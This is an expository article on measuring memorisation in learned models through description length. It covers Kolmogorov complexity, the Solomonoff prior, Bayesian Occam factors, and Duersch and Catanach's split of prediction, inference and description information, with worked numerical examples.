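# Measuring memorisation in learned models by description length: Occam's razor, Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff priors

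## Code lengths, probability and the Solomonoff prior

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. Statisticians and computer scientists use description lengths to compare explanations of data, favouring those that are short and that also shorten the description of the data. This quantifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The approach grew out of independent work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. Machine learning researchers now use it to ask whether a trained model predicts its training data because it has found a regularity in them or because it has stored them.

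Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, each pairing an input of ten binary digits with an output of 0 or 1. The inputs run in numerical order from 0000000000 to 1111100111, and the output is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One program that reproduces the table counts the ones in the input and returns the remainder after dividing by two. Another stores the 1,000 outputs in order, returns the stored digit for any input in the table, and returns 0 for every other input.

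Both programs fit the table perfectly, so testing them on its rows can't distinguish them. On the 24 ten-digit strings that the table leaves out, the rule is right every time and the lookup program is right on 12. The rule is also shorter. In Python it takes 14 characters, `s.count("1")%2`, which is 112 bits at eight bits per character. The lookup program needs 1,000 bits for the stored outputs alone, plus a short routine for reading them. A full table for twenty-digit strings would have 1,048,576 rows, each with an output to store, while the rule would still take 14 characters.

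### Codes and probabilities

A bit is a binary digit, which can distinguish between two alternatives. To send messages in bits, a sender and a receiver agree on a code, which gives each message its own string of zeros and ones, called a code word. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use an example with four messages, where 0 stands for message 1, 10 for message 2, 110 for message 3 and 111 for message 4. The sequence 1, 4, 2, 1 becomes 0111100. The receiver can split this string into code words from left to right without separators, because no code word is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code.

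Short code words are scarce. Once a prefix code uses 0 as a word, no other word can begin with 0, and half of all binary sequences are gone. A word of length l uses up a fraction 2^(−l) of them, and the fractions cannot add up to more than one. This is Kraft's inequality: a prefix code with word lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on exists if and only if

2^(−l1) + 2^(−l2) + 2^(−l3) + … ≤ 1.

In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, which leaves no room for a fifth word.

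Positive numbers that sum to one can serve as probabilities. A code word of length l therefore corresponds to a probability p = 2^(−l), and a message of probability p corresponds to a length of log(1/p) bits, with the logarithm to base 2. Conversely, a sender who starts from a list of probabilities can build a prefix code in which every word is less than one bit longer than log(1/p). Choosing a code is thus nearly equivalent to choosing a probability distribution.

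Suppose the four messages really do occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average code word is then 1.75 bits long, against 2 bits for a code that gives every message two digits. No prefix code can do better, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source:

H(P) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)).

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that the shortest achievable average always lies between H(P) and H(P) + 1.

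If the four messages in fact occur equally often, the same code averages 2.25 bits where 2 would do. The extra quarter of a bit is the price of coding with the wrong probabilities. In general, for a true distribution P and an assumed distribution Q, this price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

which is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Anything that assigns probabilities to data can therefore double as a compressor, and its divergence from the true source is the average number of bits it wastes per message.

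### Bayes' theorem in bits

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, whose theory of memorisation starts from it, apply it to the parameters θ of a model and a dataset D. Leaving out their notation for the choice of model class, it reads

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) is the probability of θ before the data arrive. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability the model assigns to the data D if θ holds. The evidence p(D) is the average of the likelihood over all values of θ, weighted by the prior. The posterior p(θ | D) is the revised probability of θ given the data.

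Taking the logarithm of one over each term turns the probabilities into code lengths. The evidence is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis after the data is the one with the smallest sum

log(1/p(θ)) + log(1/p(D | θ)),

that is, the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. A code that describes a model first and then describes the data with the model's help is a two-part code.

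The parity table shows how the sum changes as rows are added. If the rule takes 112 bits to describe, its prior is 2^(−112). The rival hypothesis that each output is a fair coin toss might take 20 bits. The rule determines every output, so its total stays at 112 bits however many rows are added. The coin hypothesis needs one more bit for each row, so the two totals are equal after 92 rows and the rule's is shorter from row 93. After all 1,000 rows, the odds in favour of the rule are 2^908 to 1.

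The lookup table also predicts every output with certainty, but storing those outputs takes 1,000 bits. Its total is 1,000 bits plus the length of the reading routine, about the same as for the coin, because the table moves the data into the model without shortening it. The two-part sum therefore ranks the table level with guessing, although a measure of fit alone would rank it level with the rule.

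The evidence, p(D), also gives a code length: log(1/p(D)) is the number of bits needed to encode the data when the code averages over all the hypotheses instead of specifying one. This is never longer than the two-part code for the best single hypothesis, because that hypothesis contributes one term to p(D), and any increase from the other terms shortens the code.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The 112-bit figure came from one expression in one programming language, and the 20 bits for the coin were assumed. A theory of description length needs a less arbitrary way of assigning lengths. Shannon's entropy is a property of a source rather than of a single message, so it does not provide one. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a huge, patternless file.

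In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Kolmogorov (1968; first published in Russian in 1965) used *War and Peace* to illustrate the difficulty with the probabilistic approach. Measuring how much information the novel contains would require placing it in a set of possible novels and giving that set a probability distribution. Kolmogorov proposed instead to measure the individual object by the programs that produce it.

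The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The program runs on a fixed universal machine, the reference machine, which can simulate any other computer. In the version that Grünwald and Vitányi use, no halting program is the beginning of another, so the halting programs form a prefix code and satisfy Kraft's inequality. The conditional complexity K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. Kolmogorov took this "relative complexity" as the basic notion and obtained the complexity of a single object by holding x fixed.

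Conditional complexity is often the relevant measure for a learning problem. Suppose the inputs in the parity table were 1,000 ten-digit strings drawn at random. Writing down the whole table would take about 10,000 bits, nearly all of them for the inputs. But the complexity of the outputs given the inputs would be small, because a program given the inputs only has to count ones.

Regular strings have low complexity. A run of n zeros needs about log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, because a program of fixed size can print it given n. The double-logarithmic term comes from writing n in a prefix code. The first n binary digits of π need no more than that, again up to a constant, though they look patternless. A program can print any string by containing it in full, which requires as many bits as the string itself plus a small overhead.

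Most strings cannot be compressed much. At most 2^m strings have complexity m or less, so at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of strings of length n can be compressed to m bits. If coin tosses had generated the 1,000 bits in the table's output column, the chance that some program could save at least 100 of them would be at most 1 in 2^100. A short program for a long column of data is therefore strong evidence against pure chance.

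K(x) is a property of the string x, not of the particular program that prints it. The rule and the lookup table print the same 1,000 outputs, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is the same in both cases, and it is low. Even the full behaviour of the lookup program, including its zeros beyond the last row, can be described briefly as parity for the first 1,000 inputs and 0 afterwards. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore show whether the data have a short rule, but telling whether a particular model uses that rule requires a description length for the model in its existing form.

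Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity agree on average when the source is simple. For a source with a computable distribution f, Grünwald and Vitányi give the bounds

0 ≤ Σ f(x) K(x) − H(f) ≤ K(f) + O(1),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f and O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on f. The shortest programs compress a source's messages, on average, to within K(f) bits of what someone who had the true probabilities could achieve. The gap is the cost of describing the source itself.

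### The invariance theorem

A different reference machine gives different program lengths. The invariance theorem puts a limit on the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Kolmogorov stated the invariance theorem in a conditional form. A programming method is any computable way of turning a program and an input into an output, and K_φ(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x under method φ. There is a method A such that, for every other method φ, K_A(y | x) ≤ K_φ(y | x) + C(φ) for all x and y, where the constant C(φ) depends only on φ.

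The proof works by simulation. Suppose all programming methods are numbered in a standard list. A reads its program as a number n followed by a string q, and does with q what method n would do. The number is written in a prefix code, which makes clear where it ends. If φ is number n on the list and q is the shortest program for y under φ, then the pair (n, q) is a program for y under A. It is longer than q by the bits that encode n, and n depends only on φ, not on x or y. Applying the argument in both directions to two universal machines gives the two-sided bound.

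Grünwald and Vitányi present the same argument with LISP and Java. One can write a Java compiler in LISP, so anyone with a short Java program for x also has a LISP program for x that is longer by a fixed amount, roughly twice the length of the compiler. A LISP compiler written in Java bounds the difference in the other direction. The constant does not grow with the data, though it can matter a lot when the data are few. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" choices of language to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

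### The Solomonoff prior

Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes Kolmogorov complexity as a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction. Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence continues, and using Bayes' theorem for this requires a prior. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed deriving one from a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make the machine produce it. Solomonoff described the 1964 paper as containing few rigorous results, and the theorems came later.

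The cleanest definition feeds the machine with coin tosses. The probability that the first L tosses spell out a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x, which is the sum

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|s|)

over all programs s whose output begins with x, where |s| is the length of s. To avoid counting anything twice, the sum includes a program only if removing its last bit would spoil the match. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds a correction. Some programs print x and then compute for ever without printing anything else, so P(x0) and P(x1) together fall short of P(x). Rescaling the two at each step, so that they share the whole probability, gives a normalised prior P′. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is P′(x1)/P′(x).

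The Solomonoff prior combines two old principles. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) contrast Epicurus, who held around 300 BC that one should never discard a theory consistent with the observations, with William of Ockham, who advised discarding all but the simplest. The prior keeps every program that fits the observations, but applies Occam's razor by degree, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length.

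The Solomonoff prior predicts with a weighted mixture of all the programs that fit the data, not just the shortest. Suppose four programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and three of 11 bits that print a 0 next. The shortest program alone predicts a 1 with certainty. The mixture weights the programs in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, so it predicts a 0 with probability 3/5. In a 1960 report, summarised in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff already treated the shortest input as an approximation to the prior probability, not as its definition. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* develops the theory without using the shortest program at all.

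The mixture also includes lookup tables that fit the data, but they have little effect on its predictions. Of the programs that store 1,024 outputs, one for every ten-digit binary string, 2^24 match the 1,000 rows of the parity table, and all have the same length. For each of the 24 remaining inputs, half of these programs store a 0 and half store a 1, so as a group they favour neither output. Their combined weight is also tiny compared with that of the parity rule.

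A more serious competitor is a program that follows parity up to row 1,000 and returns 0 after that. It has to specify the switching point and the exception. If that takes 30 extra bits, the program's weight is about a billionth of the parity rule's, so it stays in the mixture but has very little influence.

### How fast the predictions improve

The main argument for the Solomonoff prior is a theorem about its errors, which Solomonoff published in 1978. Let μ be the true source: any process that generates bits with computable probabilities. At each step, compare the probability that P′ gives to a 1 with the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* states the result as

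E Σ [P′(next bit is 1 | x1…xm) − μ(next bit is 1 | x1…xm)]² < −½ ln c.

The sum runs over the steps m = 1, 2, …, n, E is the average over sequences that μ generates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c is positive and satisfies P′(x)/μ(x) > c for every string x. It depends on the reference machine, and −ln c is approximately K ln 2, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The total expected squared error is therefore at most about 0.35 K, however long the sequence is.

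The mixture includes μ with a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so P′ can never assign a string much less than 2^(−K) times the probability that μ assigns it. Coding the data with P′ therefore takes at most about K more bits than coding them with μ. On average, this excess is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at the individual steps. For a single binary prediction, the squared difference in probability is at most half the divergence, measured in natural logarithms. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

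Suppose a source has a complexity of 112 bits, the figure for the parity rule. The squared errors then sum to at most about 39. If the source is deterministic, the bound on wasted bits also limits how often P′ can assign the actual next bit a probability below one half. Each time it does, it wastes more than one bit, so this can happen at most about 112 times in an unlimited sequence.

Solomonoff concluded that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n. That holds if the errors decline steadily, but their total can be finite even with isolated large errors late in the sequence. The theorem is also much weaker for complicated sources. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies the method "for long sequences of low complexity". For a source that takes a million bits to describe, the total squared error could reach nearly 350,000 without violating the bound.

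A further theorem in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* covers pairs of questions and answers, which is the form of the parity table and of most supervised learning. One of Solomonoff's examples pairs descriptions of mushrooms with the label "edible" or "poisonous". The mixture runs over functions that assign probabilities to answers. Each function starts with a weight of about 2^(−l), where l is the length of its shortest description, and this weight is then multiplied by the probability the function gave to each answer that occurred. If the process behind the answers can be described in k bits, the expected squared error, summed over all the symbols of all the answers, is less than k ln 2.

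Solomonoff himself raised an objection to this result. A system that has answered many algebra questions until its errors are small will surely do badly if the questions suddenly switch to linguistics. He replied that a process able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that handles only algebra. The switch therefore raises k, and the larger k allows for the new errors.

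All these guarantees are for the exact mixture, which no program can compute. They may not hold for a close approximation. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation's total squared error can grow exponentially with the complexity of the source, even when its divergence from the mixture is arbitrarily small.

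## Separating model complexity from prediction information

The Solomonoff prior gives less weight to longer programs, and a program's length includes the general form of the model, its parameter values and any data stored in it. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach separately measure the bits needed to describe a kind of model, the bits its parameters gain from the data, and the bits its predictions save in describing the observed labels. They can then treat memorisation as added model complexity that exceeds the bits saved by better predictions.

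### Information as a change in belief

Suppose a classifier gives each of the ten digits probability 0.1 before it sees an image of a handwritten zero, and afterwards gives 0.952 to the digit 0 and about 0.001 to the digit 3. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, which is 3.02 bits. When Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, deliberately mislabelled the image as a 3, the divergence stayed the same because its formula doesn't use the label. The divergence measures how far the prediction moved, but not whether it moved towards the truth.

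Their own measure brings in a third distribution, r, for the best current understanding of what is true. The information gained in moving from belief q0 to belief q1 is the average, under r, of the logarithm of their ratio:

I_r[q1‖q0] = Σ r(z) log(q1(z)/q0(z)),

with an integral in place of the sum when z is continuous. Once someone has seen the label, r puts all its probability on that label. With the wrong label the classifier's prediction is worth −7.11 bits, and with the correct one it is worth log(0.952/0.1) = 3.25 bits. Moving from the prediction to certainty takes a further 10.44 bits in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Either way the total is log 10, or 3.32 bits, apart from rounding. That is what it takes to single out one of ten equally likely digits.

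Four requirements lead to this formula. Information must be an average under r, it must add up over independent variables, it must be zero when belief does not change, and it must never be negative when belief moves to r itself. The first two requirements restrict the averaged quantity to the logarithm of a product of powers of r, q1 and q0. Because an unchanged belief must give zero for every r, r must drop out of the product and the powers of q1 and q0 must sum to zero. This leaves a multiple of log(q1/q0). The fourth requirement makes the multiple positive, and its size is a choice of unit.

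When r equals q1, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also obeys a chain rule, which means the information about two variables equals the information about the first plus the average information about the second given the first.

### Describing priors instead of programs

In *Parsimonious Inference*, a description ψ is a sequence of symbols that specifies a prior. An interpreter turns ψ into a probability distribution p(θ | ψ) over a model's parameters θ, and turns each θ into predicted probabilities for the labels. For example, a decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no comparisons until each case reaches an end point, called a leaf. The description specifies the comparisons but not the probability of each label at each leaf, which is learned from the data.

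The generalised length of a description is

ℓ(ψ) = log|A1| + log|A2| + … + log|An|,

where |Ai| is the number of symbols available at position i. If every symbol is a binary digit, this is the ordinary length in bits. Larger alphabets avoid waste. The outcome of rolling a fair die takes one symbol out of six, or 2.585 bits, while the best binary code for a single roll averages 2.667. The alphabet can also depend on earlier symbols. In the authors' code for trees, a node starts with one bit that marks it as a leaf or a branch. A branch then needs a symbol for the feature it tests, which costs log k bits if there are k features, and a code for the threshold.

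If all the symbols available at each position are equally likely, a description has probability

p(ψ) = 2^(−ℓ(ψ)).

This is the parsimony hyperprior. It halves the weight of a description for each extra bit, as the Solomonoff prior does for programs.

Solomonoff's theory doesn't need a separate layer of priors, because a program can contain any model together with its settings. Duersch and Catanach add the layer for practical reasons. Searching over programs means searching over discrete strings, and it isn't always possible to tell in advance whether a program will halt. Even after finding some good programs, a researcher can't be sure that they represent the whole mixture well. Short descriptions of priors are easier to find, and the numerical details can then be worked out with Bayes' theorem, which often takes fewer bits than writing them into a program.

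Restricting what an interpreter can express weakens the guarantee. An interpreter that can express only decision trees cannot simulate one that can express only polynomials, so the invariance theorem no longer limits how much their description lengths differ. The choice of interpreter is therefore a substantive assumption, although the authors propose a way to compare interpreters in a common language.

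### The shortest program and the mixture

The information measure gives a new reason to prefer Solomonoff's mixture to the single shortest program. Suppose each program a starts with probability 2^(−ℓ(a)), and a learner then restricts belief to the set B of programs that reproduce the data. Write p(B) for the combined prior weight of those programs, and let

q*(a) = 2^(−ℓ(a)) / p(B).

For any belief q confined to B, the information gained is

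D(q‖p) = log(1/p(B)) + D(q‖q*).

The last term is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so the smallest possible change in belief is log(1/p(B)) bits. This is Corollary 3 of *Parsimonious Inference*. Here q* is Solomonoff's weighting of the programs that fit. Putting all belief on the shortest of these programs instead requires a change equal to its full length, the Kolmogorov complexity.

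In the earlier example, four programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and three of 11 bits. Their combined weight is 2^(−10) + 3 × 2^(−11) = 5 × 2^(−11). The mixture therefore encodes the data in log₂(2^11/5) ≈ 8.68 bits, compared with 10 bits for the shortest program alone.

For programs that halt, the saving can never be large. By the coding theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits to Leonid Levin, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string B exceeds log(1/p(B)) by at most a constant that does not depend on B. Long programs therefore carry little of the posterior weight. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) bounds the probability of a program at least k bits longer than the shortest by a constant times 2^(−k). For monotone machines, which print their output piece by piece and need never halt, Péter Gács showed that no constant bounds the gap between complexity and log(1/p(B)).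 Even a small saving can come with a different prediction, as in the four-program case.

### Three terms for learning

Theorem 2 extends the same reasoning to labels, parameters and descriptions at once. Before seeing the labels y, the learner's joint belief is

p(y | θ) p(θ | ψ) p(ψ).

The inputs are known throughout, so the notation omits them. After seeing the actual labels y*, the learner holds

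r(y) q(θ | ψ) q(ψ),

where r is certain of y*, and the two q's are whatever beliefs about parameters and descriptions the learner adopts. The total information gained is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later belief and the earlier one. By the chain rule it equals

D(q(ψ)‖p(ψ)) + E D(q(θ | ψ)‖p(θ | ψ)) + E log(1/p(y* | θ)),

where E is an average over the beliefs q. The last term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the learner's models.

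The next step is to compare those bits with the cost under a fixed baseline p0, such as guessing every label with equal probability:

log(1/p(y* | θ)) = log(1/p0(y*)) − log(p(y* | θ)/p0(y*)).

The baseline cost, log(1/p0(y*)), is the same whatever the learner believes. Minimising the total change in belief is therefore the same as maximising

ω = E log(p(y* | θ)/p0(y*)) − E D(q(θ | ψ)‖p(θ | ψ)) − D(q(ψ)‖p(ψ)).

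The positive term is prediction information, the bits that the model saves on the observed labels. The divergence between beliefs about θ is inference information, the bits by which the data have narrowed down the parameters. The divergence between beliefs about ψ is description information. With the parsimony hyperprior it becomes

D(q(ψ)‖p(ψ)) = E ℓ(ψ) − S(q(ψ)),

where S is entropy. A learner who settles on one description pays its full length. One who keeps four 10-bit descriptions and gives them equal probability pays 10 − 2 = 8 bits.

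Prediction information measures only how well a model predicts the labels, because its reference distribution, r, puts all its probability on the observed labels. Two parameter settings that give those labels the same probabilities therefore have the same prediction information, however different they are internally. Inference and description information instead depend on how much of the space of parameters and descriptions the learner has ruled out, whether or not that helps predict any label. The number of labels also limits prediction information but not model complexity. Against a uniform baseline, 1,000 binary labels offer at most 1,000 bits of prediction information, because no model can give them a probability above one.

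The direction of the divergence also matters. If the two beliefs were swapped, every description to which the learner assigns zero probability would contribute an infinite amount, and a practical learner has to assign zero probability to infinitely many descriptions.

Why should a learner want to change its beliefs as little as possible? Duersch and Catanach appeal to a principle of minimum information: once a learner knows a predictive pattern, new labels bring little news. Corollaries 4 and 5 provide a firmer argument. For a fixed description, prediction information minus inference information can be rewritten as

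log(p(y* | ψ)/p0(y*)) − D(q(θ | ψ)‖p(θ | y*, ψ)).

Only the second term depends on q(θ | ψ), and it is zero when q is the exact Bayesian posterior. Applying the same manipulation to the belief about descriptions shows that the best such belief is also the exact posterior. With unlimited computing power, the objective therefore reproduces Bayes' theorem. It becomes useful when the exact posteriors cannot be computed, because it still ranks the approximations that a learner can compute.

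### One leaf of a decision tree

A single leaf is enough to calculate every term. Suppose ten training cases reach it, nine with the label A and one with the label B. Let θ be the probability of A, and let the prior be flat, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The evidence is

∫ θ⁹(1 − θ) dθ = 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110.

Encoding the ten labels in order therefore takes log 110 = 6.78 bits. The uniform baseline takes 10 bits, so the net saving is 3.22 bits.

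To divide this saving into its parts, one averages over the posterior, whose density is 110 θ⁹(1 − θ). Under that density the averages of the natural logarithms are

E ln θ = −(1/10 + 1/11) = −0.191,

E ln(1 − θ) = −(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) = −2.020.

The average code length of the labels is (9 × 0.191 + 2.020)/ln 2 = 5.39 bits, so prediction information is 10 − 5.39 = 4.61 bits. Because the prior density is 1, inference information is the average of log(110 θ⁹(1 − θ)), which is 6.78 − 5.39 = 1.39 bits. The difference between the two is again 3.22 bits. Marking the node as a leaf takes 1 bit of description, which leaves ω = 2.22 bits.

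Other sets of ten labels give different balances under the same prior and baseline:

| Labels | Prediction information | Inference information | Description information | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 A, 0 B | 8.69 | 2.15 | 1 | 5.54 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 4.61 | 1.39 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 5 A, 5 B | −0.63 | 0.81 | 1 | −2.44 |

With five examples of each label, the leaf does worse than the baseline even without a complexity penalty. Its posterior is centred on one half but also gives weight to other values of θ, which predict the labels less well than a fair coin does.

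The nine-to-one leaf also shows why learning a number can take fewer bits than writing it down. Suppose an interpreter required every leaf to state θ in advance as a binary fraction. In one of the paper's codes, 7/8 takes 4 bits, and no other fraction in that code gives a better total here. Using 7/8 would give 5.27 bits of prediction information and no inference information. After subtracting 4 bits for the fraction and 1 for the leaf, only 0.27 bits would remain, against 2.22 for the flat prior. The flat prior does better because ten labels do not determine θ precisely, and it uses bits only for the precision they justify.

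Description information matters more when the tree could grow. Suppose there is one feature, and a threshold at its midpoint separates the nine A's from the B. Splitting there raises the saving from 3.22 bits to 5.68, because the two new leaves have a combined evidence of 1/10 × 1/2. But the description grows from 1 bit to 5, with one bit for the branch, two for the threshold and one for each leaf. The split adds 4 bits to the description and only 2.46 to the saving, so the single leaf is better. With 90 A's on one side and 10 B's on the other, the same split would still add 4 bits to the description but would raise the saving by about 41.

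### The Bayesian Occam's razor

Without the description term, and with the exact posterior, the objective reduces to

log(p(y*)/p0(y*)) = prediction information − inference information.

This is a form of the Bayesian Occam's razor, which the physicist David MacKay developed for comparing models. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) illustrates it with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In one theory, each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. In the other, each number is a cubic function of the previous one, with three fractions as coefficients. Both theories can fit the sequence perfectly.

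MacKay lets the first number and the added integer each range from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101² combinations produces the data, so the evidence for the addition theory is about 0.0001. For the cubic theory, each numerator ranges from −50 to 50 and each denominator from 1 to 50, and the evidence is about 2.5 × 10^(−12). If the two theories start out equally probable, the odds in favour of addition are about forty million to one.

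The data take 13.3 bits to encode under the addition theory and 38.6 bits under the cubic one. Both theories predict perfectly once their parameters are known, so all of these bits are inference information. The cubic theory gives a longer encoding because it spreads its probability over many more sequences, so MacKay needs no prior preference for simplicity to favour the addition theory here.

For a model with one continuous parameter, MacKay approximates the evidence as

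best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width).

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width. Doubling the range of the prior halves this factor and adds one bit to the penalty, provided the data fix the parameter equally well. MacKay describes the factor's logarithm as a measure of the information gained about the parameters, but it is not quite the same as inference information. In the nine-to-one leaf, the best fit is θ = 0.9, which saves 5.31 bits, and the exact ratio of the evidence to the best-fit likelihood gives a penalty of 2.09 bits. Duersch and Catanach's measures give a saving of 4.61 bits and a penalty of 1.39 bits. Subtracting the penalty from the saving leaves 3.22 bits in both cases. The amount counted as complexity therefore depends partly on whether one scores the model's best parameter value or its whole posterior.

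The razor also takes the prior as given. MacKay acknowledges that the ranges in the number example are subjective assumptions, and writes that "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". But a modeller who had already seen the data could choose a prior that allows only a first number of −1 and an added integer of 4. The model's evidence would then be 1, and its inference information zero.

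The description term closes this loophole, at least within a fixed interpreter. If each number is stated using one of 101 possible symbols, describing the tailored prior takes 13.3 bits, the same as the inference information the flat prior required.

If the learner uses an approximation instead of the exact posterior, prediction information minus inference information equals the evidence lower bound, up to the baseline constant. This bound is the standard objective in variational inference, where a learner picks the best distribution from a manageable family. The bound is lower than the log evidence by the divergence between the approximation and the true posterior, so a poor approximation can make a good model look worse than it is.

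### Two-part codes

Weighing models by message length is much older than this framework. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) judged classifications of objects by how concisely they encoded the objects' attributes. Their work grew into the minimum message length principle. Jorma Rissanen independently developed the minimum description length principle in the 1970s. Both principles have a version that uses a two-part code, in which the sender picks the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest.

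Stating a hypothesis from a finite list takes the same number of bits however long the data are. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example of a sender and receiver who have agreed on nine possible codes for the data, so that naming the best one takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. A continuous parameter is harder to state because its exact value could take infinitely many digits. Using fewer digits shortens the statement of the hypothesis but usually lengthens the encoding of the data.

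Wallace's exact solution, strict minimum message length, groups the possible datasets and assigns one parameter value to each group to minimise the expected length of the whole message. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to minimum message length inference*, work out the groups for ten binary trials with a flat prior. The solution uses only four estimates of the success probability: 0 for no successes, 0.25 for one to four, 0.7 for five to nine and 1 for ten.

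If A counts as a success, this code encodes θ = 0.7 for the leaf. The group contains five of the eleven equally likely counts, so naming it takes log(11/5) = 1.14 bits. The labels in order then take 6.37 bits, for a total of 7.51 bits, compared with 6.78 for the evidence code. The difference depends on the counts. For seven A's and three B's, the two-part message is 0.42 bits shorter than the evidence code, because 0.7 is the best fit. Averaged over all eleven counts, the two-part message is 0.19 bits longer.

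Finding the best groups is NP-complete in general, so researchers use approximations. The most popular, Wallace and Freeman's (1987), sets the precision of each parameter by how sharply the likelihood changes around it. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) describes this as replacing the global division of the data with a local calculation. MacKay notes that in simple cases the resulting length of the parameter description is almost identical to the logarithm of the Occam factor, and he sees no advantage in using message lengths over working directly with probabilities.

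A thought experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp shows how inference information contributes to the total code length. The sender draws θ at random from the posterior, using the bits of an unrelated message as the source of randomness, and then states θ to very high precision. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, they can work out the posterior and recover the unrelated message from the choice of θ. On average, the number of bits used to state θ minus the number recovered is exactly the inference information. For the leaf, this is 1.39 bits, and the labels take another 5.39, for a total of 6.78. The two-part code doesn't recover any bits this way, which helps to explain why *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls it generally suboptimal among universal codes.

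Minimum message length minimises the expected length under a prior, while more refined versions of Rissanen's approach minimise the worst-case excess length over the best hypothesis in hindsight. Duersch and Catanach object that two-part methods end with a single model, whereas Bayesian reasoning calls for a distribution over models. They allow that a learner with limited resources may have to choose one model, but regard this as a decision about usefulness, not a statement of belief.

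Duersch and Catanach also describe the prior in minimum message length as subjective, though their own choice of interpreter is somewhat subjective too. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a two-part code for neural networks can use any prior over the weights, and that this choice determines which networks count as simple. They prove that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their minimum length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the dataset. Such a code must be able to express every computable model, which makes its exact minimum incomputable. Duersch and Catanach avoid this problem by restricting their interpreters, so their codes are not universal.

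Training an ordinary network usually produces a single value for each parameter, not a posterior. If the prior over a parameter is a smooth density, any exact value has probability zero, and settling on it would take infinite inference information. To apply the three terms to such a network, one can round the values or put a distribution around them. In their polynomial experiments, Duersch and Catanach include rounded coefficients in the description itself, so inference information is zero and description information accounts for all of the model complexity.

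## Memorisation as excess model complexity

A change to a model can increase both prediction information and model complexity. Duersch and Catanach call this memorisation when the change adds more complexity than the improved predictions of the training labels can justify. The split that isolated the single B in the nine-to-one leaf is a small example.

### Memorisation and overtraining

In overtraining, a model's predictions on unseen data improve at first and then get worse. Duersch and Catanach complain that people often confuse this with memorisation, which they first describe informally as unjustifiable confidence in the training labels. The confusion matters because, if memorisation were just overtraining, stopping training at the right moment would prevent it.

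The usual way to find that moment is cross-validation, which holds back some of the data and monitors the predictions on them. To test it, Duersch and Catanach fitted polynomials of degree 20 to 12 points. Such a polynomial has 21 coefficients, which can vary in at least nine independent directions without affecting the fit. In the leave-one-out version, they trained 12 models, each with a different point held back, and averaged the predictions, but the averaged curve still had artefacts.

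Holding back data leaves less for training, and a single held-back point is a poor guide to when to stop. A thought experiment removed both problems by training on all 12 points and using 1,000 extra points from the true source to choose when to stop. Averaged over 12 random starts, the results again showed artefacts that followed the few observations closely and with confidence. The proposed explanation is that training may never pass through a simple polynomial on its way to a good fit, in which case no stopping point would be good.

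They concede that using cross-validation to choose the degree as well would have limited the complexity. But they argue that most large models, including neural networks, have no comparable ordering from simple to complex. One could restrict which weights are non-zero, but the number of patterns to try grows exponentially.

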